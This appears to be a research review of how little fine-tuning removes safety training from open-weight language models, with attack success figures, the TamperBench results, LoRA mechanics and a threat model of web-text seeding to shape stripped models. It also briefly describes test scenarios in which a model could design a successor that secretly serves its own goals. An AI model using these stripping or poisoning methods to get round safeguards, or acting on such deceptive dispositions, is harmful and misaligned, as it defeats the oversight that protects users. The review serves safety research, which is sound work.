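# Removing Safety Training from Open-Weight Models, and Whether Pretrained Dispositions Return

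## Pretraining, safety training and who can change a released model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Open-weight models can be nearly as capable as the best commercial ones. Gillin (2026) reported in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. An Amazon executive placed it slightly behind the latest closed models and ahead of the best ones from a few months earlier. Its licence lets organisations run, fine-tune, modify and redistribute it free of charge, subject to an acceptable use policy.

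Before release, developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as a helpful assistant. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a few hundred examples can be enough to remove the refusals. It is less clear how the altered model will behave. It may be the same assistant without the refusals, or habits it picked up from web text during pretraining may return. If they do, someone who plants text on the web today could influence models that other people download and strip of safety training years from now.

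### The stages of training

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the full training recipe for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model is small by current standards, but its training stages follow the usual order. The counts below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General web text | 500 billion tokens |
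| Midtraining | Longer documents, higher-quality text, some multiple-choice questions | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised post-training | 2.15 million example conversations, 150,000 of them on safety | About 4 billion tokens, in two passes |
| Preference training | Pairs of replies, one better than the other, 26,000 of them on safety | 270,000 pairs |

In pretraining the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x_T, the procedure works to reduce the sum

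−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

During pretraining, the model learns to predict text of every kind, whether it comes from a chemistry textbook, a forum argument or a story about a murderous robot. Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses different data. In this case, it also increased the amount of text the model could process at once from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. These two stages produce a base model, which, given the opening of a dialogue, continues it the way such dialogues usually go.

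Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised training teaches the model to predict the replies in example conversations. Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave safely in other ways.

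Tice and colleagues trained their model on about 137 tokens before post-training for every token of supervised conversation. Safety conversations made up 7 per cent of the examples, so if they were of average length they came to some 280 million tokens, or about one in every 2,000 training tokens. Each base model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. These figures are a fair guide to the computing required but a poor guide to influence on the model's behaviour, since safety examples come late and concern exactly the situation in which people later use the model.

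### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Supervised fine-tuning, according to Google Cloud, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and the labelled answers in the dataset. It is typically used for classification, summarisation and chat. The calculation is the same whatever the answers contain, so a hospital that wants tidy discharge summaries and a hobbyist who wants a model that will discuss nerve agents can run the same software on different data. Fine-tuning is benign when the data has no harmful content, as in the hospital's case, and harmful when the data consists of examples of compliance with harmful requests, as in the hobbyist's.

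Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, because the training software has to hold several numbers for each weight it changes. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that expense by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. For one weight matrix W, the altered matrix is

W′ = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but BA can change W along at most r independent directions.

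If d = k = 4,096, a common size in models of about seven billion parameters, full fine-tuning trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers in this one matrix. LoRA with r = 8 trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Applying LoRA to two such matrices in each of 32 layers means training about 4.2 million numbers, or 0.06 per cent of the seven billion. At two bytes each, they fit in a file of roughly 8 megabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the whole model.

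According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less and needs less training data than full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning can reach higher quality. The trained pair of matrices, called an adapter, can stay in its own file. With the preview service in Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving*, this lets customers deploy several adapters without paying for separate hardware for each. The owner can also permanently add BA to W, which leaves the model the same size and shape as the original.

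### Knowledge, compliance and disposition

A released assistant may differ from its base model in knowledge, compliance, or dispositions. Knowledge is what the model can produce at all, such as the steps of a chemical synthesis. Compliance is whether it produces what it can when a user asks. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, including those where nobody has asked for anything harmful.

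Tice and colleagues tested dispositions with short scenarios. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or loyal to the model's own objectives while it appears to evaluators to follow the specification. Refusal tests don't measure this disposition, because a model could answer every question about explosives and still choose the honest design each time, or refuse every such question and choose the deceptive one.

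There is fairly good evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that later attempts to remove it have limited success, as reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Safety training mostly leaves this knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it. Developers can instead keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text. In the studies reviewed, this gave lasting protection when developers filtered out whole fields of science or engineering, but not when they filtered to change simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. A plausible reason is that a model needs a lot of text to learn missing biology but very little to become willing to answer harmful requests.

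Tice and colleagues call a base model's starting dispositions its alignment prior, meaning the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour it draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. Ordinary safety training may not target that mix. The safety examples in their post-training data came largely from public collections about misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous capabilities, while their scenarios dealt with deception and power-seeking. If safety training never acted on a disposition, removing that training cannot reveal anything new, because anyone can already observe the disposition in the released model.

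### Downloadable weights and fine-tuning services

Tampering is any change to a released model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safety behaviour, intentionally or not. The developer cannot prevent tampering once the weights can be downloaded. The developer can supply filters that screen requests and replies, but whoever runs the model can switch them off.

The developer also cannot take back an open-weight model once it is released. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues also point to thousands of open-weight text models that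 people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more difficult.

A fine-tunable deployment gives the customer less access than open weights do, because the provider keeps the weights. The customer sends in training data, and the provider runs the training job and hosts the resulting model. The provider can therefore inspect the data, monitor how customers use the tuned model, or shut it down. These controls have not always been enough. Researchers in several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite got past a model's safeguards through this kind of service.

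How much of this route remains open in late 2026 depends on the provider. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used the service, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI models through its own cloud, has extended training of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). In November it also opened a public preview of Programmed Training, in which the customer writes the training loop and Microsoft supplies the processors (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*).

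Google is still adding to its fine-tuning service. Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The entries from the same month for three newer models, Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, do not list tuning as a feature. Amazon offers fine-tuning for a wide range of models, but most are not at the frontier. The language models on AWS's undated help page *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* are Amazon's own Nova series, Meta's Llama 3.1 to 3.3, and one older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku.

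Cloud companies have made it easier to tune open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announces that customers can retrain gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models without managing any hardware. Customers can still alter some closed models, but seldom the most capable ones, so tampering has become mainly a problem of open-weight models.

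### Who can do what

Five parties influence how a model ends up behaving. The developer gathers the text, runs the training and decides whether to publish the weights. The seeder is an outsider who can only put text where a developer's crawlers will collect it for pretraining. Seeders do not know which of their documents will survive filtering, and they have no control over post-training.

Later, perhaps years later, someone downloads the finished model and deliberately removes its safety training, usually to get answers it refuses to give. This person may never have heard of the seeder. A business may also fine-tune the model on its own records and weaken the safety training without noticing. The end user may not know that anyone has altered the model. Open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times in several countries. Casper and colleagues observe that this makes it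 easier for one party to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who is accountable for it.

Of the five, the seeder has the least access to the model. Anyone who can remove a model's safety training could also train whatever conduct they want directly into it, far more precisely than by planting web pages. Seeding makes sense only as a way to reach models the attacker will never control and the strangers who use them.

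### The argument in premises

The case for thinking that cheap removal helps the seeder runs as follows.

1. Safety training is cheap to remove from a model whose weights a person can change.
2. Removing it brings back dispositions that the model had at the end of pretraining.
3. Outsiders can shape those dispositions by seeding text on the web.
4. Therefore the cheapness of removal makes seeding more valuable to an attacker.

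The conclusion is relative to a world in which safety training could not be undone, so it could be true even if seeding were still a bad use of an attacker's time.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that pretrained dispositions return when safety training is removed. Many stripped models will explain how to build a weapon, but that is a change in compliance, and the argument requires a change in disposition. It also requires that safety training suppress the disposition without erasing it. If safety training erases a tendency that someone seeded through the pretraining data, stripping the model can't bring it back. If the tendency survives safety training intact, the released model already has it, and the person who seeded it gains nothing when somebody strips the model. This second case is plausible, because Tice and colleagues found that some effects of pretraining text lasted through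 post-training.

The claim about outsiders faces a separate problem of scale. Tice and colleagues shifted their models' dispositions with synthetic documents that made up about 1 per cent of the pretraining text, or five billion tokens. They controlled the whole corpus and could add as much as they liked, whereas an outsider needs the developer's crawlers to collect each page and its filters to keep it.

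## How little fine-tuning removes safety behaviour

The claim that a little fine-tuning can remove safety training has more direct evidence than any other step in the argument, because anyone with a graphics processor (GPU) can test it. In most experiments, researchers measure how often a released assistant complies with harmful requests, fine-tune it on a small dataset, and measure again. The contents of the dataset and the definition of harm vary between experiments.

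### Ten to a few hundred harmful examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two assistants on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The assistants were Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. They tested both on 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data, thirty for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that received a 5.

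Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent and cost less than $0.20. Using more examples made little difference, with rates of 87.0 per cent for fifty and 91.8 per cent for a hundred. OpenAI's checks on training data did not stop any of these jobs. Llama-2's rate rose slightly less, from 0.3 per cent to 50.0 per cent with ten examples and to about 80 per cent with fifty or a hundred. Training on the ten examples updated the weights only five times, whereas developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train the model to refuse.

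Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ten examples that contained no harmful content but taught the model to identify as an assistant that puts obedience to the user first. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent after three passes through the data and 87.3 per cent after ten. Llama-2 reached 72.1 per cent after five passes. In the test, each request addressed the model by its new identity and came with the same standing instructions as in training. Those instructions alone did not make the original models comply with harmful requests, so the fine-tuning caused the change. The experiment does not show how the tuned models would have answered requests without that framing.

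*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models from Meta and four other organisations in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, all with about 7 or 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning used 100 harmful examples and took an hour on one GPU, whereas Meta used roughly 100,000 examples of safety data for its chat models. The 200 test questions covered illegal activity, hate speech and malware. The training data included none of these subjects, but the tuned models still answered such questions. They also complied in longer conversations and in other languages, including French and Chinese, although the training examples were single questions in English, so they had not merely memorised the hundred answers.

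Yang and colleagues found that the tuned models still gave sensible replies to ordinary questions. They attacked assistants rather than base models partly because base models follow instructions poorly, which makes them less useful to a criminal. This amount of fine-tuning removes an assistant's refusals but leaves much of its other post-training intact, including its ability to hold a conversation and do what the user asks. The model therefore does not fully return to its state at the end of pretraining.

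Larger models were no more resistant to fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews two further attacks. Zhan and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-4 by fine-tuning it on 340 harmful examples. Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned Mixtral-Instruct and Llama 2-Chat models of up to 70 billion parameters using LoRA, with the original weights stored at reduced precision to save memory. The models refused every unsafe instruction in the test before fine-tuning and about 1 per cent afterwards.

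### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available picture of how much has changed in the three years developers have had to respond to these results. It covers 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. These include base models, assistants, and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

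Each model underwent nine kinds of tampering. Two were benign fine-tuning on ordinary passages from books, one updating all the weights and the other using LoRA. Six used harmful data: full fine-tuning, LoRA, training in French, and three variants that added wording from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to stop a model from refusing. The ninth left the weights unchanged and fed the model optimised input vectors that don't correspond to words. Each fine-tuning attack used 1,350 examples.

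For the harmfulness score Hossain and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with an automatic grader. The grader, in this case GPT-4o-mini, records whether the model refused (r = 1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise). It also marks the reply from 1 to 5 for specificity, s, and for convincingness, c. The score for one reply is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores 0, and an answer with full marks for detail and persuasiveness scores 1. After harmful tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10 per cent of the prompts on average, and its mean marks out of 5 were 4.82 for detail and 4.75 for persuasiveness. Those averages give 0.90 × (4.82 + 4.75 − 2) / 8 = 0.85, which matches the study's mean score. At that score, the model refuses about one harmful prompt in ten and answers most of the others in convincing detail.

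A real attacker who gets a poor result can change the settings and try again. To imitate this, Hossain and colleagues ran an automated search of 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack. In each trial, the search program chose training settings, such as the size and number of the weight updates, and trained the model. It then scored the model's harmfulness and tested its accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The researchers discarded any trial in which accuracy fell by more than a tenth of its original value, so a model that began at 45 per cent had to stay at 40.5 or above. They then selected the remaining trial with the highest harmfulness score. They did not run the search for the input-vector attack, because each run took seven to eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run.

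The accuracy limit excludes attacks that severely reduce the model's capability. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59 per cent before fine-tuning. Such a model will comply with nearly any request, but its answers are unlikely to be accurate enough to be dangerous.

Even with the limit, all 21 models scored above 0.74 under the worst of the nine attacks. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90 in the worst case. One of the jailbreak-style variants was usually the most damaging, averaging 0.84 across models, but plain LoRA on harmful examples averaged 0.81, so an attacker gains little from a more sophisticated method. Some models also had little safety behaviour to lose. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering.

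These figures are the best of 40 attempts, and a person who trains once with badly chosen settings may get a much lower score. This offers little protection, since each attempt is a short training run that fits on one or two data-centre chips. The scores also depend on the grader. A second grader, a small model trained to reproduce StrongREJECT scores, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 0.76 after harmful tampering instead of 0.85, though the differences between models were largely the same.

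The smallest models scored lower than the larger ones, but they did not refuse much more often. After harmful tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base refused 12 per cent of prompts and scored 0.76, while Qwen3-8B-Base refused 10 per cent and scored 0.84. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Larger models were no more resistant either, as far as anyone has checked. In preliminary tests with 64 harmful examples, LoRA and 30 trials, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. The 8-billion-parameter versions had reached 0.81 and 0.83. The largest open-weight models now have more than ten times as many parameters as Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Tuning them takes more hardware and so costs more, but the trend gives no reason to expect their refusals to be more durable.

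Safety training had no consistent effect on how models responded to tampering. The post-trained Qwen3 models were slightly less harmful than their base models. Qwen3-4B, for example, had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across the harmful attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model. The Llama-3-8B assistant, however, scored slightly higher than its base model. Both refused 10 per cent of harmful prompts after tampering, but the assistant scored higher because it gave better answers.

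Hossain and colleagues also read ten replies from each of several models. The Llama-3-8B base model continued six of the harmful prompts as if they were unfinished text instead of answering them. After LoRA tampering, the assistant built on the same base answered all ten directly. The sample is tiny, but the result agrees with what Yang and colleagues saw in 2023. The tampered model still behaves like an assistant in conversation, whether or not pretrained dispositions return.

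### Models with added defences

Four of the five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about as rarely after harmful tampering as the undefended version did. One of the four, made with a method called CRL, did better than the undefended version after benign fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 against 0.35 (lower is better), but both scored 0.85 under harmful attacks.

The exception was TAR, a method that simulates tampering during safety training. After tampering, the TAR model refused 38 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 10 per cent for the ordinary version, and its worst-case score was 0.12 lower. But TAR also made the model much less accurate. Before any tampering, it answered only 18 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because the model often wrote out an answer without giving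 its letter. When Hossain and colleagues allowed for that, accuracy rose to 24 per cent.

They then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models of 8 billion parameters. No defence both resisted the full set of attacks and left the model's abilities intact. Some worked against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was 2 per cent harmful. After some adjustment, a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score under this weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The same experiment also tested two defences against full-strength LoRA, and the scores were at least 0.82 with every version of both. Such a defence might help a business that has a few bad examples in its training data, but it would hardly slow down someone who wants to remove the refusals.

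### Harmless data

A business that fine-tunes a model on its own records may remove safety behaviour without intending to. Qi and colleagues were among the first to show this. They fine-tuned models on three public datasets that people commonly use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent, and Dolly raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent. Llama-2's rate rose from below 1 per cent to 16.1 per cent with Alpaca, 12.1 per cent with Dolly and 18.8 per cent with LLaVA-Instruct.

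Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety behaviour, though far less than a handful of harmful examples did. Larger weight updates and smaller batches generally increased the loss, so careless settings are a risk in themselves. Both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. A company that tests its tuned model only with questions about violence could therefore miss most of the change.

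Some harmless examples weaken safety behaviour much more than others in the same dataset. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) ranked the harmless examples in Alpaca and Dolly by how much of an outlier each was for the model. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100 and graded its responses to the same 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues had used. The untuned model had a mean harmfulness grade of 1.18 out of 5. Training on 100 random Dolly examples raised it only to 1.21, but training on the 100 outliers raised it to 3.71, slightly above the 3.55 from training on openly harmful examples.

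The outliers that Guan and colleagues had picked using Llama-2-7B also weakened the safety behaviour of Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, a Llama-3 model and three models from other families. Much of the harm remained after a second round of ordinary fine-tuning on 2,000 examples, so later harmless training does not reliably repair the model. Even when the outliers made up only 1 per cent of a 2,000-example dataset, harmfulness rose well above the level for a random selection. A company might have a few such examples in its data by chance, but the result for random samples suggests that this seldom matters much, at least in small datasets.

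Attackers can also prepare training data that passes a provider's content checks and still weakens refusals, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Safety Offset Learning*.

### How far to trust the measurements

Most of these studies tuned each model once or a few times. Fraser and colleagues tested how much the results vary when the experiment is repeated. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 14,624 examples each from Dolly and Alpaca. They ran every training job five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the tuned model fulfilled.

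Harmfulness rose in every case, but the size of the rise depended on chance. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Repeated tests of the same tuned model also gave different results, because its word choice is partly random. One tuned Llama model answered a racist request with a reprimand on one attempt and complied on another. A single run in which one training method looks a few points safer than another is therefore weak evidence. The jump from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent that Qi and colleagues found is far too large for this noise to explain.

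Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but the files they link to are base models. If they used those files, part of the increase may have little to do with safety. A base model fails to fulfil many requests because it has not learned to answer requests, and fine-tuning on Dolly would teach it to.

The number of fulfilled requests is also a poor measure of how harmful the answers are. One tuned model, when asked for insults to use against a relative at dinner, wrote a harmless sentence about the economy, and the automatic grader still counted the request as fulfilled. StrongREJECT partly avoids this problem by scoring the quality of the answer. But across 48 combinations of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues found correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 between changes in StrongREJECT scores and changes on three other safety tests. The tests show the same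 broad pattern but would rank individual models somewhat differently.

### Six training objectives

The person who fine-tunes a model also chooses the training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives on tasks in mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, and used LoRA with the same settings throughout:

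- Ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training.
- Conditional fine-tuning, which puts a control marker such as "safe" or "unsafe" in front of the input.
- Inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts, in the hope that the model will show the behaviour only on request.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines supervised training with a comparison of preferred and rejected answers.
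- KL-regularised fine-tuning, which is meant to hold the model's output probabilities close to those of the original.

The jailbreak success rates in this comparison are for five jailbreak prompts, so they are not comparable with results for plain harmful requests. The training objectives differed little with 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training data, but diverged from about 200,000 tokens. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on school mathematics problems, the success rate rose fastest under supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At 800,000 tokens it was 8.7 per cent with ORPO and 9.3 per cent with inoculation prompting, but the inoculated model solved 73.5 per cent of the mathematics problems, against 60.0 per cent for the ORPO model.

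The differences between objectives are less clear when averaged over all training budgets. On the mathematics data, supervised fine-tuning averaged 8.5 per cent, lower than every objective except ORPO at 6.8. KL regularisation had the worst average, 11.5 per cent, although Vennemeyer and colleagues credit it with slowing the rise. On the other three datasets, every objective averaged between 10.8 and 12.4 per cent, with overlapping margins of error. The comparison is also uneven because the rejected answers for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones, which gave those two methods information about safety that plain supervised training lacked. The study supports the conclusion that long training on harmless data tends to do more damage than short training, but it is much weaker evidence about which objective to choose.

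Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested something closer to a disposition by giving the tuned models questionnaire items on narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy and measuring how often the answers matched the trait. Supervised training on correct solutions to mathematics problems made matching answers more frequent, but the increase was clear only at 400,000 tokens or more. ORPO and KL regularisation produced no measurable change. Scores for toxicity, truthfulness and gender bias stayed broadly stable. Harmless tuning can thus change more than refusals. The experiment cannot show whether the shift uncovered a tendency from pretraining or produced a new one, because it did not vary the pretraining data.

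### When harmless tuning does little damage

Some newer models keep almost all of their safety behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,000 examples from a cleaned-up version of Alpaca. They graded the replies to three sets of harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, with higher grades for more harmful replies. Mean grades ranged from 1.00 to 1.69, close to where the models had started. When the same models were tuned on openly harmful data, mean grades ranged from 3.24 to 4.74.

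Identity-shifting data of the kind that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety behaviour in 2023 had little effect on these models, with grades between 1.00 and 1.75. The tests may not be equivalent, because Qi and colleagues addressed their models by the new identity. The mild effect of Alpaca is also hard to attribute to one cause, because the models were newer and the dataset was smaller and cleaner than in the 2023 experiment.

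How much fine-tuning damages safety seems to depend a good deal on how far the training data differs from what the model would have written anyway. In one experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written. With the same LoRA procedure, training the model on its own answers did far less damage than training it on the original ones. With Dolly's questions, the model was even slightly safer after the first pass.

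Adding a few safety examples to the training data also helps. When Qi and colleagues added 500 to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8 per cent to 19.7 per cent, still well above the 5.5 per cent measured before fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues saw an improvement when they added as few as five safety examples to their 100 outliers. Both remedies depend on someone wanting the model to stay safe.

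A provider that keeps the weights can add safeguards to every fine-tuning job. In 2025 Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca through OpenAI's service and $37.95 to fine-tune it on Dolly. The tuned models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original. The job log recorded a safety evaluation, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added further safeguards during or after training. In 2023 OpenAI's service had accepted ten openly harmful training examples.

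Researchers have reliably removed safety training, with little fine-tuning, from every open-weight model they have tested in this way. Fine-tuning for other purposes removes it only partially and unpredictably. This difference matters to anyone who plants text on the web and hopes that strangers will later uncover its effects on models. People who remove safety training on purpose will do so thoroughly, but they are a small, self-selected group. Many more businesses tune models for ordinary work, and many of them will leave the safety training largely in place.

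### Budgets and results

The studies use different scales, so numbers are best compared within a row. "Top grade" is the share of replies that GPT-4 graded 5 out of 5, "mean grade" is an average on a scale of 1 to 5, and StrongREJECT runs from 0 to 1.

| Study | Model | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful or identity-shifting data** | | | |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples, under $0.20 | Top grade: 1.8% before, 88.8% after |
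| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | Top grade: 0.3% before, 80.0% after |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 passes | Top grade: 0% before, 87.3% after |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 100 harmful examples, one GPU-hour | Complied on subjects absent from the training data |
| Zhan and colleagues, in the review by Fraser and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples | Safeguards removed |
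| Lermen and Rogers-Smith, in the same review | Llama 2-Chat up to 70 billion parameters, Mixtral-Instruct | Harmful data, LoRA | Refusals: 100% before, about 1% after |
| Hossain and colleagues | 21 models up to 8 billion parameters | 1,350 examples per fine-tuning attack, best of 40 trials | StrongREJECT: worst case above 0.74 for every model |
| Hossain and colleagues | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 64 harmful examples, best of 30 trials | StrongREJECT: 0.93 after |
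| **Harmless data** | | | |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, one pass | Top grade: 5.5% before, 31.8% after |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca, one pass | Top grade: 0.3% before, 16.1% after |
| Guan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 random Dolly examples | Mean grade: 1.18 before, 1.21 after |
| Guan and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 outliers from Dolly | Mean grade: 1.18 before, 3.71 after |
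| Fraser and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 14,624 Dolly examples, four passes | Unsafe requests fulfilled: 73% to 82% after, depending on the seed |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,000 cleaned Alpaca examples | Mean grade: 1.13 to 1.69 after, depending on the test |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 800,000 tokens of school mathematics | Jailbreak success: 8.7% after with ORPO, 9.3% with inoculation prompting |

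## Why a small weight change is enough

Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so fine-tuning on a handful of examples only has to stop the model's refusals. Since 2024, researchers have studied what safety training does change, first in the model's replies and internal activity, and more recently in the geometry of its weights.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2 and Gemma assistants of about 7 billion parameters with their base models. They used the same 330 harmful instructions as the 2023 fine-tuning experiments, paired each with a harmful answer, and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token of that answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

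D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)].

Here p(v) is the probability the assistant gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the base model's probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one of them opens a refusal. If the assistant gives that token 99 per cent and the base model gives it 10 per cent, the divergence is about 2.2.

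On harmful answers, the token predictions of safety-trained models differed from those of their base models much more over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer. Safety training had mostly changed how a reply begins, a pattern Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of its responses to harmful requests.

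Base models have already learned that a refusal, once begun, usually continues, so opening a reply with a refusal is often enough to keep it safe. When the base models' replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama-2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. A harmful opening has the opposite effect. The Llama-2 assistant went on to produce harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0 per cent of the time when given the first forty.

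The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a very unlikely first token makes the whole reply very unlikely. Suppose a model gives a compliant first token a probability of 0.001 and the rest of the harmful answer, once begun, a probability of 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0009. Raising only the first token's probability to 0.9 raises the whole answer's probability to 0.81, and the model doesn't need to learn anything new about the later tokens.

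When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the gradients, which determine the weight updates, were largest for the first few tokens of each reply. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

They then repeated the attack with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, set much higher for the first five tokens than for later ones. After this training, 4.6 per cent of replies were harmful, compared with 88.9 per cent after ordinary training. This is better evidence than the divergence measurements, because it shows that limiting changes to the first few tokens largely prevents the damage. The penalty doesn't stop someone who has the weights, since they can train without it.

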